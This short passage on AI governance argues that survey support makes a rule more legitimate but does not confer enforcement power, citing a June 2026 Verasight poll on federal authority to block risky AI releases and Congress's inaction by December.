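A good survey can show that a rule has wide support, and a well-run panel can show that people still accept it after hearing the objections. Such evidence makes the rule more legitimate but doesn't give anyone the power to enforce it. In June 2026, 81 per cent of Verasight's respondents wanted the federal government to have authority to block the release of an AI system found to pose a risk. By early December, Congress had not granted that authority, although federal officials had held back two models through informal pressure.
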